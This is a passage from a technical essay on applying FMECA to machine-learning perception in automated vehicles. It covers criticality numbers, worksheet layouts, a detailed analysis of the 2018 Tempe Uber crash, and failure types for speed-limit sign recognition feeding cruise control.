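The tracker's step fits under "next-higher" on the detector sheet only because the tracker's output is also the output of the whole perception subsystem. If another module sat between the tracker and the planner, the entry would have to describe that module's output. The braking step shares a column with the collision on the detector sheet but has its own cell on the sheet one level up, so a reader needs the sheets together to see the full chain.

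The planner responds correctly to the input it receives, so none of these rows lists a planner failure, and a search of the planner's own rows will not find this collision.

The perception sheet also departs slightly from a strict reading of the standard by using separate entries in the last two effect columns. The next level up is already the whole car, so both columns should hold the same entry, as they do for the motor in the air compressor. The standard's instructions allow some latitude, because they call for the effect on "operation and function" in the middle column and the "total effect" in the last. Separate entries show the interruption in braking, which the link to 1-A depends on.

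### The tracker's tolerance, second failures and driving situations

The tracker's nine frames belong in the detector's row, under compensating provisions. The Department of Defense accepts design features at any indenture level there, so the tracker can be a different item from the detector. The department's examples are redundant items, safety devices and alternative modes of operation, and a tracker running on old data is closest to the last.

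The entry should state that the tracker compensates for at most nine frames, and only if a track already exists. "Tracker compensates" alone would suggest that the problem is solved. The provision on the vehicle sheet is the driver, and when a provision depends on a person, the analyst should also consider what that person might do wrong. A driver who has watched the car stop for a hundred lorries may well wait a second too long before intervening when it fails to stop for one.

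The tracker is designed to stop tracking after nine missed frames, so its doing so is not a second failure. If the car also had an emergency brake (item 1.4) with its own radar, the missed vehicle alone would lead to a hard stop, and a collision would require a second failure, in the emergency brake. The Department of Defense requires a mark on such an end effect but prescribes no symbol. A workable entry would be "Hard stop. DOUBLE FAILURE with 1.4-A: collision."

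The mark also affects the separate list of single failure points that the report must include. These are failures that cause the system to fail and that no redundancy or alternative procedure covers. The missed vehicle belongs on that list unless the emergency brake covers it, which requires the two systems to be separate. If the emergency brake gets its objects from the same detector, one miss disables both systems and the mark is wrong.

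The same failure mode needs several rows because its effect depends on where the car is and what it is doing:

| Row | Driving situation | End effect | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1-A | Approach at 54 km/h, vehicle already tracked | Collision | Tracker, for nine frames; driver |
| 1.1.1-B | Same approach, no detection so far | Harder braking, or a collision if the misses go on | Driver only, as there is no track to hold |
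| 1.1.1-C | Waiting behind a stopped vehicle | Car sets off and bumps it | Tracker, for nine frames; driver |
| 1.1.1-D | Vehicle parked off the road | None | Nothing needed |

A merged row would have to take the severity of the worst situation and might list the tracker as a provision, although the tracker is useless in situation B. The analyst can split the rows further by operational mode. If the car can also drive with nobody on board, the rows for that mode cannot list "driver brakes".

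### The criticality number

The second form repeats the number, item, function, failure mode, phase and severity, and adds the figures for a criticality number:

*C* = *β* × *α* × *λ* × *t*

- *β*, the failure effect probability, is the probability that the loss in the severity column follows once the failure mode has occurred.
- *α*, the failure mode ratio, is the share of the item's failures that take this form. The shares for all of an item's modes add up to one.
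- *λ* is the item's failure rate, usually per hour or per million hours.
- *t* is the operating time in the mission phase.

In an invented example, the detector fails 0.002 times an hour, half of its failures are long misses of a stationary vehicle, and the car drives for 8 hours a day. That gives 0.5 × 0.002 × 8 = 0.008 such misses a day. If one in ten ends in a fatal collision (*β* = 0.1), then *C* is 0.0008, or one fatal collision in 1,250 days. If *β* is 0.01, *C* is 0.00008, or one in 12,500 days.

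The Department of Defense leaves *β* to the analyst's judgement, within these bands:

| Failure effect | *β* |
|---|---|
| Actual loss | 1.00 |
| Probable loss | More than 0.10, less than 1.00 |
| Possible loss | More than 0, up to 0.10 |
| No effect | 0 |

The "possible loss" band includes both 0.1 and 0.01 and has no lower limit except zero, so two analysts can agree on the description and still get criticality numbers that differ by a factor of ten, or a thousand.

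Linked sheets can reduce the guesswork, because the analyst can calculate *β* from the links. Suppose half of the long misses happen close enough to the stationary vehicle to matter, and in one of five such cases the driver brakes too late. Then *β* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. These figures are also invented, but someone could measure them separately, the first from recorded drives and the second in a driving simulator. For *β* to be 0.01, the driver would have to brake too late in only one of 50 such cases.

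*β* and *λ* must also refer to the same event. The analyst can count either single missed frames, which gives a very high *λ* and a tiny *β*, or runs of 29 missed frames, which gives a low *λ* and a much larger *β*. Combining *λ* from a test report that counts single frames with *β* from simulations that begin with a 29-frame gap gives a number that is wrong by orders of magnitude.

To compare items, the analyst adds up the criticality numbers of each item's modes within one severity category. In the standard's example, an item has a failure rate of 7.2 per million hours, *β* is 0.5 and the phase lasts one hour. Two Category II modes, with ratios of 0.3 and 0.2, contribute 1.08 and 0.72, for a total of 1.80 per million. The third mode is in Category IV, so the analyst leaves it out of this sum. The Department of Defense says these numbers rest on subjective judgements and are useful only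 for setting relative priorities, a caution that applies even more to neural networks than to transistors.

### Why a constant failure rate fits a detector poorly

Multiplying *λ* by *t* assumes that failures build up steadily with operating time. The standard takes *λ* for electronic parts from a military handbook and adjusts it for conditions. In the example above, the 7.2 is a base rate of 0.10 multiplied by 1.5 for one stress factor, 40 for the environment and 1.2 for quality. The German car industry association's guide *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (VDA, 2025), which covers AI models, notes that software has no reliable failure probabilities and that a quantitative estimate is usually impossible.

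A bigger problem is that a detector's misses depend on what the car meets. A car meets hundreds of stationary vehicles in eight hours of city driving but hardly any in eight hours on an empty motorway. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) therefore simulate a car that alternates between normal and hazardous conditions. In three of their six cases, an accident requires a hazard and a failure to recognise it at the same time. In drone recordings of German motorways, they found a hazard about every 18 seconds on average, lasting about 4 seconds. They also note that a hazardous environment may be especially hard for the perception system, in which case *λ* and *β* rise together and the analyst can't estimate them separately.

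In one set of their results, a perception system that overlooks one hazard in 10,000 gives the car almost a 2% chance of a severe accident in 9,100 hours of driving. Overlooking five in 10,000 raises it to about 8%. Their model assigns a fixed probability of an accident to each overlooked hazard, however long the system overlooks it, so duration could hardly have mattered. Their finding that duration has a negligible effect seems to contradict Czarnecki and Kuwajima's analysis, but it isn't evidence that long gaps are safe.

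Counting operating cycles instead of hours partly solves this problem. The Department of Defense allows *t* to be a number of operating cycles, and one approach to a stationary vehicle can serve as a cycle. Suppose the car makes 40 such approaches in its eight hours and the detector has a long miss in one of every 5,000. With *β* at 0.1, *C* is again 0.0008. On a route with 400 approaches, *C* is ten times higher, a difference that would not appear if *t* were eight hours for both routes. The probability per approach still varies with the weather and the type of vehicle, so the separate rows are still needed.

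The standard also has a version for when failure rates are missing, in which the analyst assigns each mode a level from A (frequent) to E (extremely unlikely). These levels can be defined as shares of the item's overall failure probability, from more than 20% for A to less than 0.1% for E. This version is probably the more honest choice for a new detector, though a share doesn't measure how often the detector fails in total.

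### From perception errors to collisions

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, attach numbers to the step between a perception error and a collision. (MTBF is the mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision.) The authors work at Intel and Mobileye. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error is dangerous:

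collision rate = perception error rate × probability of a dangerous situation

This is the criticality formula in other clothes. The error rate takes the place of *α* × *λ*, and the probability of a dangerous situation takes the place of *β*. For motorway driving, they treat a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is slowing down or is less than five seconds from a collision. They took the shares from 150 hours of drone recordings:

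| Speed | Share of driving time | Dangerous share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Multiplying across and adding up gives 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five can become a collision. In the standard's terms that is a "probable loss". The share is nearly three times as high in the slowest range as in the fastest, which is another reason for separate rows. (The paper prints the overall figure once as 0.176, which is the value for the middle range. Its results match 0.199.)

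The formula can also give the maximum rate of severe misses for a target accident rate. On German motorways, human drivers cause about one accident with severe or fatal injuries in every 130,000 hours. To reach one in 100,000 hours, a car could have at most five severe misses in that time. A miss is severe if it could cause an injury in the two worst classes of ISO 26262.

Oboril and colleagues then used the formula to estimate a collision rate from the measured errors of a public lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings. The detector made three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. The researchers counted each frame as an error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper has "per second", a misprint) and one severe collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error would have given one collision every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that one miss of 500 frames and 100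 misses of five frames get the same error rate, although the two cases differ greatly in practice.

There are two other reasons to be careful about using the 19.9% as *β* for the stationary vehicle. The calculation treats every severe miss in a dangerous situation as a collision, which is too pessimistic for a miss of one frame. The recordings also show flowing traffic, where stationary vehicles in the lane are rare. Oboril and colleagues suggest a separate branch of the calculation for standing obstacles, with its own probability.

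### Layouts with a single effect field

Carmakers mostly use a different form. In June 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American industry body, and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced two sets of rules suppliers had to follow in parallel. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists GM, Ford, Stellantis, BMW and Volkswagen among the companies that accept it. According to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a summary from VDA's quality centre (VDA QMC), the handbook introduced the "focus element" and builds a failure chain around it.

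Rowzee (2020), in *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach*, explains the chain. The failure mode belongs to the focus element, the effect to the level above and the cause to the level below. With the perception subsystem in focus, the chain for the missed vehicle is:

- Effect: the car does not brake.
- Mode: the vehicle is missing from the object list.
- Cause: the detector does not report the vehicle.

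To follow the chain further, the analyst moves the focus up a level. With the car in focus, "does not brake" becomes the mode and the collision becomes the effect. The linking rule is the same as on the three sheets, but this layout enforces it because the form shows only three adjacent levels at a time. However, the detector's row has no column for the end effect. The collision is two links away, and the reader may never reach it if a supplier keeps one of the sheets in between.

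In an article sponsored by a training company, Rowzee objects that the handbook has analysts look for causes inside components, although most design-related failures start at the interfaces between them. The missed-vehicle example supports her objection. If the detector's gaps last 29 frames and the tracker tolerates gaps of only nine, each part may meet its own specification, and the cause is the mismatch between them.

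The handbook has a supplement for monitoring and system response, FMEA-MSR, which covers the product in customers' hands. According to VDA, the analyst rates how often a fault occurs in operation and how well the vehicle monitors for it, then adds detection and response to the failure network. The response can lower the severity. For example, if a radar check detects that an object is missing from the camera's list and the car brakes in time, the effect changes from a collision to a hard stop. The Department of Defense form has the same information in its detection and compensation columns, but its severity rating still depends on the worst potential outcome. A tracker that silently bridges a gap would not count as monitoring, because the fault goes undetected. VDA also warns that the supplement covers only operating states that someone has specified, so the worksheet has no row for an overturned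 lorry unless someone has specified that case.

Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, cuts the form down further. Its template for software components, *FMEA (Failure Modes and Effects Analysis)*, has only one effect field, for the effect "on the element", which is the local effect. It has no field for the effect on the perception subsystem or the car. Other fields identify the entry, link it to the component's architecture and to a fault from a standard list, and record whether the mitigation is sufficient.

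Most of the 15 entries in the template's fault list concern messages or timing, such as a message arriving late or a process never finishing. A detector that misses a lorry still sends its message on time and in the right format, so the only entry that fits well is "Process calculates wrong result(s)", which would also have to cover phantom objects and wrong labels. The mitigation field can point to a requirement on the component or on whoever uses it, so the tracker's nine frames could be recorded there as a condition of use. One effect field may be enough for a component that will be used in many different vehicles, but someone must then write the worksheets for the higher levels.

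### Two published tables that shorten the chain

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) analyses an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. The robot recognises objects with a neural network, and the team tested it in a simulated water tank. Their hazard table comes from a HAZOP, a method that uses guide words such as "too late" and "wrong value" to find deviations from the intended design. The row for a wrong value between object detection and path planning gives misclassification as the cause. Its consequence cell lists erratic navigation, unsafe distance to assets, collision with assets and failed inspection.

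These four consequences could be a sequence or a set of alternatives. The robot might come too close to a pipeline because it navigates erratically, or because it mistakes the pipeline for something that needs less clearance. It might also fail the inspection without touching anything. The mitigation cell lists three measures, including acoustic guidance and a minimum reliability for the classifier, but a reader cannot check which measure prevents which consequence. The reader also cannot give each consequence its own severity or *β*, although a repeat dive and a damaged oil pipeline are very different losses.

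Dong and colleagues acknowledge that HAZOP results are difficult to turn directly into fault trees, so they add a step that spells out the events in between. Their fault tree runs from the misclassification through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance. This restores most of the chain, but the tree stops before the collision, so the reader still can't see how often an unsafe distance leads to one.

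The second table is in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (April 2026), where Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner assess five weaknesses of neural networks with the hazard analysis from ISO 26262. They assume a car with separate modules for sensing, perception, planning and control, but the hazard they list for lack of generalisation is "Failure to detect objects in unseen conditions leads to collision", with no mention of a tracker or planner in between. The row for slow networks does include a step in between, a failure to brake or steer in time.

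This kind of analysis classifies hazards of the whole vehicle, which does not require recording every internal step. Leaving steps out becomes a problem when developers derive requirements from the analysis. The safety goal in the same row is reliable detection and classification in diverse and previously unseen scenarios, which places the whole requirement on the network. A reader cannot tell whether a collision takes one missed frame or 29, or whether the tracker was assumed to help. The row also doesn't show that a longer tracker memory or an independent emergency brake might reduce the risk more cheaply than a better detector would.

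## The Tempe crash of 2018: changing labels and a lost movement history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car hit and killed a woman whom its sensors had first detected 5.6 seconds earlier. Unlike the earlier examples, in which an object goes missing from the detector's output, the software tracked her until the impact. But it kept changing its label for her, and other parts of the system handled the changes badly.

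The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* concentrates on the software. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added a lidar, radars, cameras and its own driving software. It was a development vehicle with an operator behind the wheel, and its design is a poor guide to automated cars today. NTSB does not explain how the software chose its labels, but it does say that developing such systems relies on machine learning, so an analyst can reasonably treat the classifier as a learned component.

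### From first detection to impact

The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, at a place without a crosswalk. The car was about 107 m away when it first detected her, travelling at 71 km/h in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Movement history | Predicted path | Car's response | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None yet | None | None | 1.8 |
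| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | None, as the object counts as new | Stays put | None | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Discarded | Stays put | None | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Kept since 4.2 | Along the left lane | None | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Discarded at each change | Switches between the two paths above | None | 2.7 to 3.9 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Discarded | Stays put | None | 4.0 |
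| 2.5 | Bicycle | Kept since 2.6 | Along the left lane | None | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | Other | Discarded | Stays put, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Discarded | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Label unchanged | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Too late |

The last column gives the steady braking that would have stopped the car just short of the point of impact. These figures are calculated from the recorded speeds and do not come from the NTSB. The software limited braking to 7 m/s², and police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Until 2.5 seconds before the impact, firm but ordinary braking would have been enough.

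The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. The software had slowed the car from 72 km/h for a right turn on its planned route, not in response to her.

### Why the predicted path stayed wrong

The software gave every object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. The label determined the object's presumed goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. The software then combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

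When the label changed, the software predicted the object's path again without using its earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path.

These rules discarded the most useful information the car had, which was the woman's earlier positions. She walked roughly 9 m across the road between the first detection and the impact, or about 1.6 m per second (estimated from the NTSB's lane widths). Two of her positions a second apart would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, however the software classified her.

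The NTSB gives no reason for discarding the history. One possible reason is that a new label sometimes means the sensors are now detecting a different object, so the old positions would be misleading. If so, the rule would be sensible for a classifier that rarely changes labels, but dangerous when the label changes every few tenths of a second.

*What's my role?* (2024), which uses the crash as a worked example of how to assign responsibility, attributes the failed prediction to the path information lost each time the label changed. The timeline suggests this is only part of the explanation. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the software kept the pedestrian's movement history. She walked nearly 2 m sideways in that time, yet the software still predicted a path straight along the left lane. The goal that came with the wrong label apparently outweighed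 her recorded positions.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) identifies the lack of a single consistent label as the cause instead. But if the label had consistently been "vehicle", the software would have kept predicting that she would move along the left lane. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only while the label stayed at "pedestrian".

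NTSB also writes that, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, the system never labelled her a pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with its own description of the software, in which the missing crosswalk affects the goal and not the label. Elsewhere, NTSB says the system could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would jaywalk. The classifier's failure to recognise a person pushing a bicycle remains unexplained.

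### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software finally placed her in the car's path, and its plan to steer around her no longer worked. Uber had a special rule for such emergencies, which it defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. (Engineers call the second quantity jerk.) The rule had these steps:

1. For one second, the software held back its braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this time but got no alert.
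2. If braking within the two limits could then prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gently. It did not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The NTSB accepts that a delay may be technically reasonable, but concludes that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

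The delay began only if the situation already required more than the limits allowed. After another second at nearly 70 km/h, the car was about 19 m closer and needed to brake even harder. Step 2 could therefore help only if the hazard had moved away or the software had misjudged it. If the hazard was real and stayed in the road, the rule led almost inevitably to step 3.

However, the delay probably mattered less in Tempe than its notoriety suggests. With the jerk limit at 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was longer than the time left. If the software had started braking immediately within its limits, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. These rough calculations treat the point of impact as fixed, but they indicate that the outcome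 was mostly due to what happened in the four seconds before the delay began.

### The chain as worksheet rows

NTSB did not carry out an FMECA, so what follows is an interpretation of its findings. The item is the classifier. The failure mode is a label that changes repeatedly while the object stays the same. For comparison, the table also has a row for a missed pedestrian, turned on its side:

| Column | Missed pedestrian | Pedestrian with a changing label |
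|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Person present, not reported | Person reported, with several different labels within seconds |
| Local effect | Output lacks the person | Output has the person in the right place under a new label |
| Next-higher effect | No track, or a track running on old data | History discarded; predicted path wrong |
| End effect | No braking; death | Braking too late; death |
| Detection method | None | None until an alert 0.2 seconds before impact |
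| Compensating provisions | Tracker's memory; operator | Operator |
| Severity | I | I |

A worksheet with only the first row, "present, not reported", would not have covered the Tempe crash, because the software's output included the pedestrian from 5.6 seconds before impact. The tracker's memory, which helps greatly with short gaps in detection, did not help here because the software discarded it. Salvi and colleagues consider only missed detections. That scope is legitimate for a paper on monitoring a detector, but a safety case with the same scope would omit this chain of effects.

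Adding a row for "wrong label" would only partly solve the problem, because an analyst would probably imagine a label that stays wrong, in which case the software keeps the history. Applying "intermittent operation" from the Department of Defense checklist to the label as well as to the detection would have produced the right row, one for a label that keeps changing. The analyst would then have had to ask whoever wrote the path prediction code what it does when a label changes, since they could not learn this from the classifier itself.

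The usual accuracy tests do little to reveal this failure mode. As *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* points out, the metrics for image classifiers generally score each frame separately. A classifier that calls a van a car for ten frames and then a lorry for ten frames gets the same score as one that alternates between the two labels every frame, if both are wrong equally often. Under Uber's rules, the alternating classifier would have lost the van's history 19 times and the other only once.

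Despite the classifier's error, the position was right, so a path predictor that kept the history and gave more weight to observed movement could have tolerated the error. The rules that made the error dangerous were in the code that used the label, so the easiest repair was probably there. Retraining the classifier would have made label changes rarer but left their effect just as severe.

The next-higher entry is correct if the classifier and the path predictor belong to one subsystem that outputs a set of predicted paths. If path prediction belongs to the planner instead, the next-higher effect is only an unstable label in the object list, which a reviewer might well consider harmless.

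Unstable labels also appeared in a later crash. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a Cruise robotaxi stopped tracking a pedestrian two seconds before a collision in October 2023, and then classified and tracked her only intermittently. Unlike in Tempe, another car, driven by a human, had hit the pedestrian first.

### The missing emergency brake and the distracted operator

The Volvo's factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered these systems incompatible with Uber's because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands.

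Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, the car avoided her without having to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. It may also be optimistic because the simulated braking began at about 70 km/h, just above the 69 km/h that NTSB gives as the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, repeated the scenario on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially before hitting it. NTSB's statement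 that the system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash seems about right.

That left the operator, who had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down toward the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last glance began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

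The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, 74 m from the point of collision, and the NTSB calculates that it would have stopped in time if full braking had begun within the next 1.9 seconds. This limit seems too strict, because it appears to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time to impact, and a braking car covers much less ground in that time than one at constant speed. Based on distance, the operator had about 2.7 seconds to start braking.

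In FMECA terms, the factory braking system and the operator were both compensating provisions, but the single-failure rule treats them differently. The design had the factory system switched off, so its absence is not a second failure alongside the changing label, and the system cannot be listed in the compensating provisions column. The same applies to Uber's braking rule, which worked as intended.

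If the analyst assumes that the operator is watching, as she is supposed to be, the end effect becomes "operator brakes" and the row looks acceptable. The exception for undetectable failures prevents this. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement, but nothing warned her of a problem until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The analyst therefore has to add a second failure, an operator who is not looking, and mark the death as the effect of a double failure.

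Even then, "double failure" makes the outcome sound less likely than it was. If a label failure had occurred at a random moment on that trip, the operator would have been looking down about one time in three. A third is only a rough value for *β*, because many of her glances were too short to matter and an attentive operator can also react too late, but it falls within the standard's "probable loss" band. Uber's infrequent checks of in-car video also found 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. NTSB says research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer.

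Uber had also removed a compensating provision a few months earlier. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second employee who recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave this task to the driver, who used a tablet. The change allowed the company to run more cars. The NTSB considers it the loss of a layer of safety, because the second person could also watch the road and reminded the driver to pay attention. The Department of Defense requires analysts to update an FMECA when the design changes. An update at that point would have listed one distractible person as the only compensating provision for a Category I failure.

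Someone could have written this row before the crash. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for these encounters, but its software assigned no goal to jaywalking pedestrians.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. By then it had made changes at almost every link in the chain:

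| Link in the chain | 2018 test car | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Label change | History discarded | History kept |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal | May have the goal of crossing |
| Emergency braking | One-second delay; no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | No delay; hard braking even if it only softens the crash |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and braking | Off | On, with separate radar frequencies and a rule for conflicting commands |
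| People in the car | One operator | Two, with a camera that detects when the driver looks away |

Uber also set up a separate safety department and began work on a formal safety management system, which it expected to take four to five years.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the company, the new version correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of 88 m. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

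This is encouraging, but it doesn't show which change made the difference. The new software got the label right, so the simulation did not test whether keeping the history would have saved her if the label had kept changing. A more informative test would have fed the old, unstable labels into the new path prediction. The company also ran the simulation itself, on a crash that its engineers had studied for months.

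Uber reported that removing the delay had caused no increase in false alarms, but that result comes from driving at up to 40 km/h. A car travelling at 40 km/h can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 72 km/h, so far fewer situations would count as emergencies.

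## Speed-limit sign recognition feeding cruise control

In Tempe, a changing label did harm indirectly, through the code that predicted the woman's path. In a car that reads speed-limit signs, the cruise control acts directly on the neural network's label, so if the network outputs "50", the car slows to 50. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) uses such a system to check whether the carmakers' standard list of failure types also works for learned components.

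The camera produces digital images of the road with a required resolution, colour format and frame rate. The network finds signs in the images, classifies them and tracks them from one image to the next. It passes on any new speed limit and the distance to where the limit starts, which is normally at the sign. The cruise control then uses the engine, gearbox and brakes to reach the new speed comfortably.

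Many cars display the speed limit and leave the speed to the driver. If the network in such a car misreads an 80 sign as 30, the display shows the wrong limit and most drivers will ignore it. If the same network feeds the cruise control, the car brakes. The failure mode is the same in both cases, but the end effect is very different because the driver no longer chooses the speed and can only correct it.

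According to Campean and colleagues, drivers and experts complain online about harsh braking when the car reads a limit as too low, and about missed signs that leave the car driving above the limit. This evidence is thin because it comes from what they call a cursory search and includes no counts. Their one news report, from January 2023, describes a Volkswagen whose cruise control accelerated without warning, which sounds more like a limit read as too high.

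### Failure types for a category and for a quantity

The AIAG and VDA handbook lists seven ways a function can fail, two of which, exceeding function and delayed function, were new in the 2019 edition. The handbook also calls for measuring a failure in the same unit as the function. Campean and colleagues also ask what kind of variable that unit describes. The speed limit is a category, one of a fixed set of values that a country puts on its signs, while the distance is a quantity in metres.

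| Failure type | Meaning in the handbook | Speed limit (category) | Distance (quantity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No function | Inoperable, or fails suddenly | No limit reported | No distance reported |
| Partial | Loss of performance | Wrong limit | Distance too short |
| Degraded | Loss of performance over time | Does not apply | Error grows over time |
| Intermittent | Starts and stops at random | Limit comes and goes | Distance comes and goes |
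| Unintended | Operates without command or at the wrong time | Limit reported without a sign | Distance reported without a sign |
| Exceeding | Operates above the acceptable threshold | Does not apply | Distance too long |
| Delayed | Operates after the intended interval | Counts as intermittent or no function | Distance arrives late |
| Early (the authors' addition) | Not in the handbook | Limit arrives early | Distance arrives early |

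The entries for a wrong limit, a late limit and an overestimated distance come from the paper, as do the two that do not apply. Most of the other examples are illustrations.

Degraded function and exceeding function do not apply to the speed limit as failure modes, because a category can only be right or wrong. Campean and colleagues treat any wrong value as partial function, whatever the cause. This simple classification hides gradual degradation. If the camera lens gets scratched over the years, the network may misread more and more signs. Each reading is still either right or wrong, but the error rate rises.

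The network outputs the speed limit as a category, but the car uses it as a number, so the size and direction of an error matter a great deal. Reading an 80 as 70, an 80 as 30, or a 30 as 80 all count as "partial function". An analyst should use at least two rows, one for limits read too low and one for limits read too high.

Campean and colleagues add "early function" as a failure type because analysts could otherwise classify the same event differently. A correct limit that arrives early would count as unintended function, while an early quantity could count as either unintended or intermittent function, depending on what the system was doing before. The new type also prompts engineers to ask what happens if an output comes too soon.

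It is a useful prompt, but they did not test whether it makes analysts agree more often. The case study is their own analysis of one system. Some overlap also remains. If a car reads the 100 sign at the edge of a village and accelerates before reaching it, one analyst could record an early limit and another a distance that is too short.

The paper also analyses the speed limit and the distance separately, because the distance can be correct even if the limit is wrong. This works for a misread sign but not for a missed one, which removes both outputs at once. The paper does recommend accounting for such a correlation where it exists.

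### From the sign to the road

The paper ends before the effects, which Campean and colleagues describe as the next step. The drivers' complaints supply the beginning and end of two chains, and the block diagram gives the order of the parts. The steps marked "inferred" fill in the rest, for a car travelling at 80 km/h:

| Entry | Limit read too low | Sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Passes another 80 sign (inferred) | Approaches a 50 sign (inferred) |
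| Failure mode | Limit too low (paper) | Sign not recognised (paper) |
| Local effect | Sign reader outputs 30 (inferred) | Sign reader outputs no new limit (inferred) |
| Next-higher effect | Cruise control feature slows the car to 30 (inferred) | Cruise control feature holds 80 (inferred) |
| End effect | Harsh braking (paper); car behind may hit it (inferred) | Car breaks the speed limit (paper); crash more likely (inferred) |
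| Detection method | Driver feels the braking (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| Compensating provision | Driver accelerates (inferred) | Driver brakes (inferred) |

The item one level above the sign reader is the whole cruise control feature, which contains both the sign reader and the speed controller. The speed controller is only downstream of the sign reader.

The first chain is incomplete. A wrong limit alone does not explain harsh braking, because the cruise control is supposed to slow the car comfortably. Slowing from 80 to 30 km/h over 100 m takes about 2.1 m/s², which is firm but not alarming. Over 30 m it takes 7.1 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Harsh braking therefore requires a wrong limit and either a short distance or a controller that ignores the distance. A cap on how hard the car may brake for a sign would soften the effect without any change to the network.

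In the second chain, the sign reader reports a limit only when it changes, so "no new limit" is the normal output on most stretches of road. A missed sign produces the same output, which makes it an undetectable failure as the Department of Defense defines the term. The analyst therefore has to consider the case where the driver also misses the sign.

The effect of missing a sign can also last longer than that of missing a vehicle. A detector that misses a stationary vehicle in one frame can still detect it in later frames until the car reaches it. Once the car has passed a sign, the detector can no longer see it, and the cruise control may hold the old speed until the next sign, perhaps several kilometres later.

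### Wrong inputs belong to the preceding function

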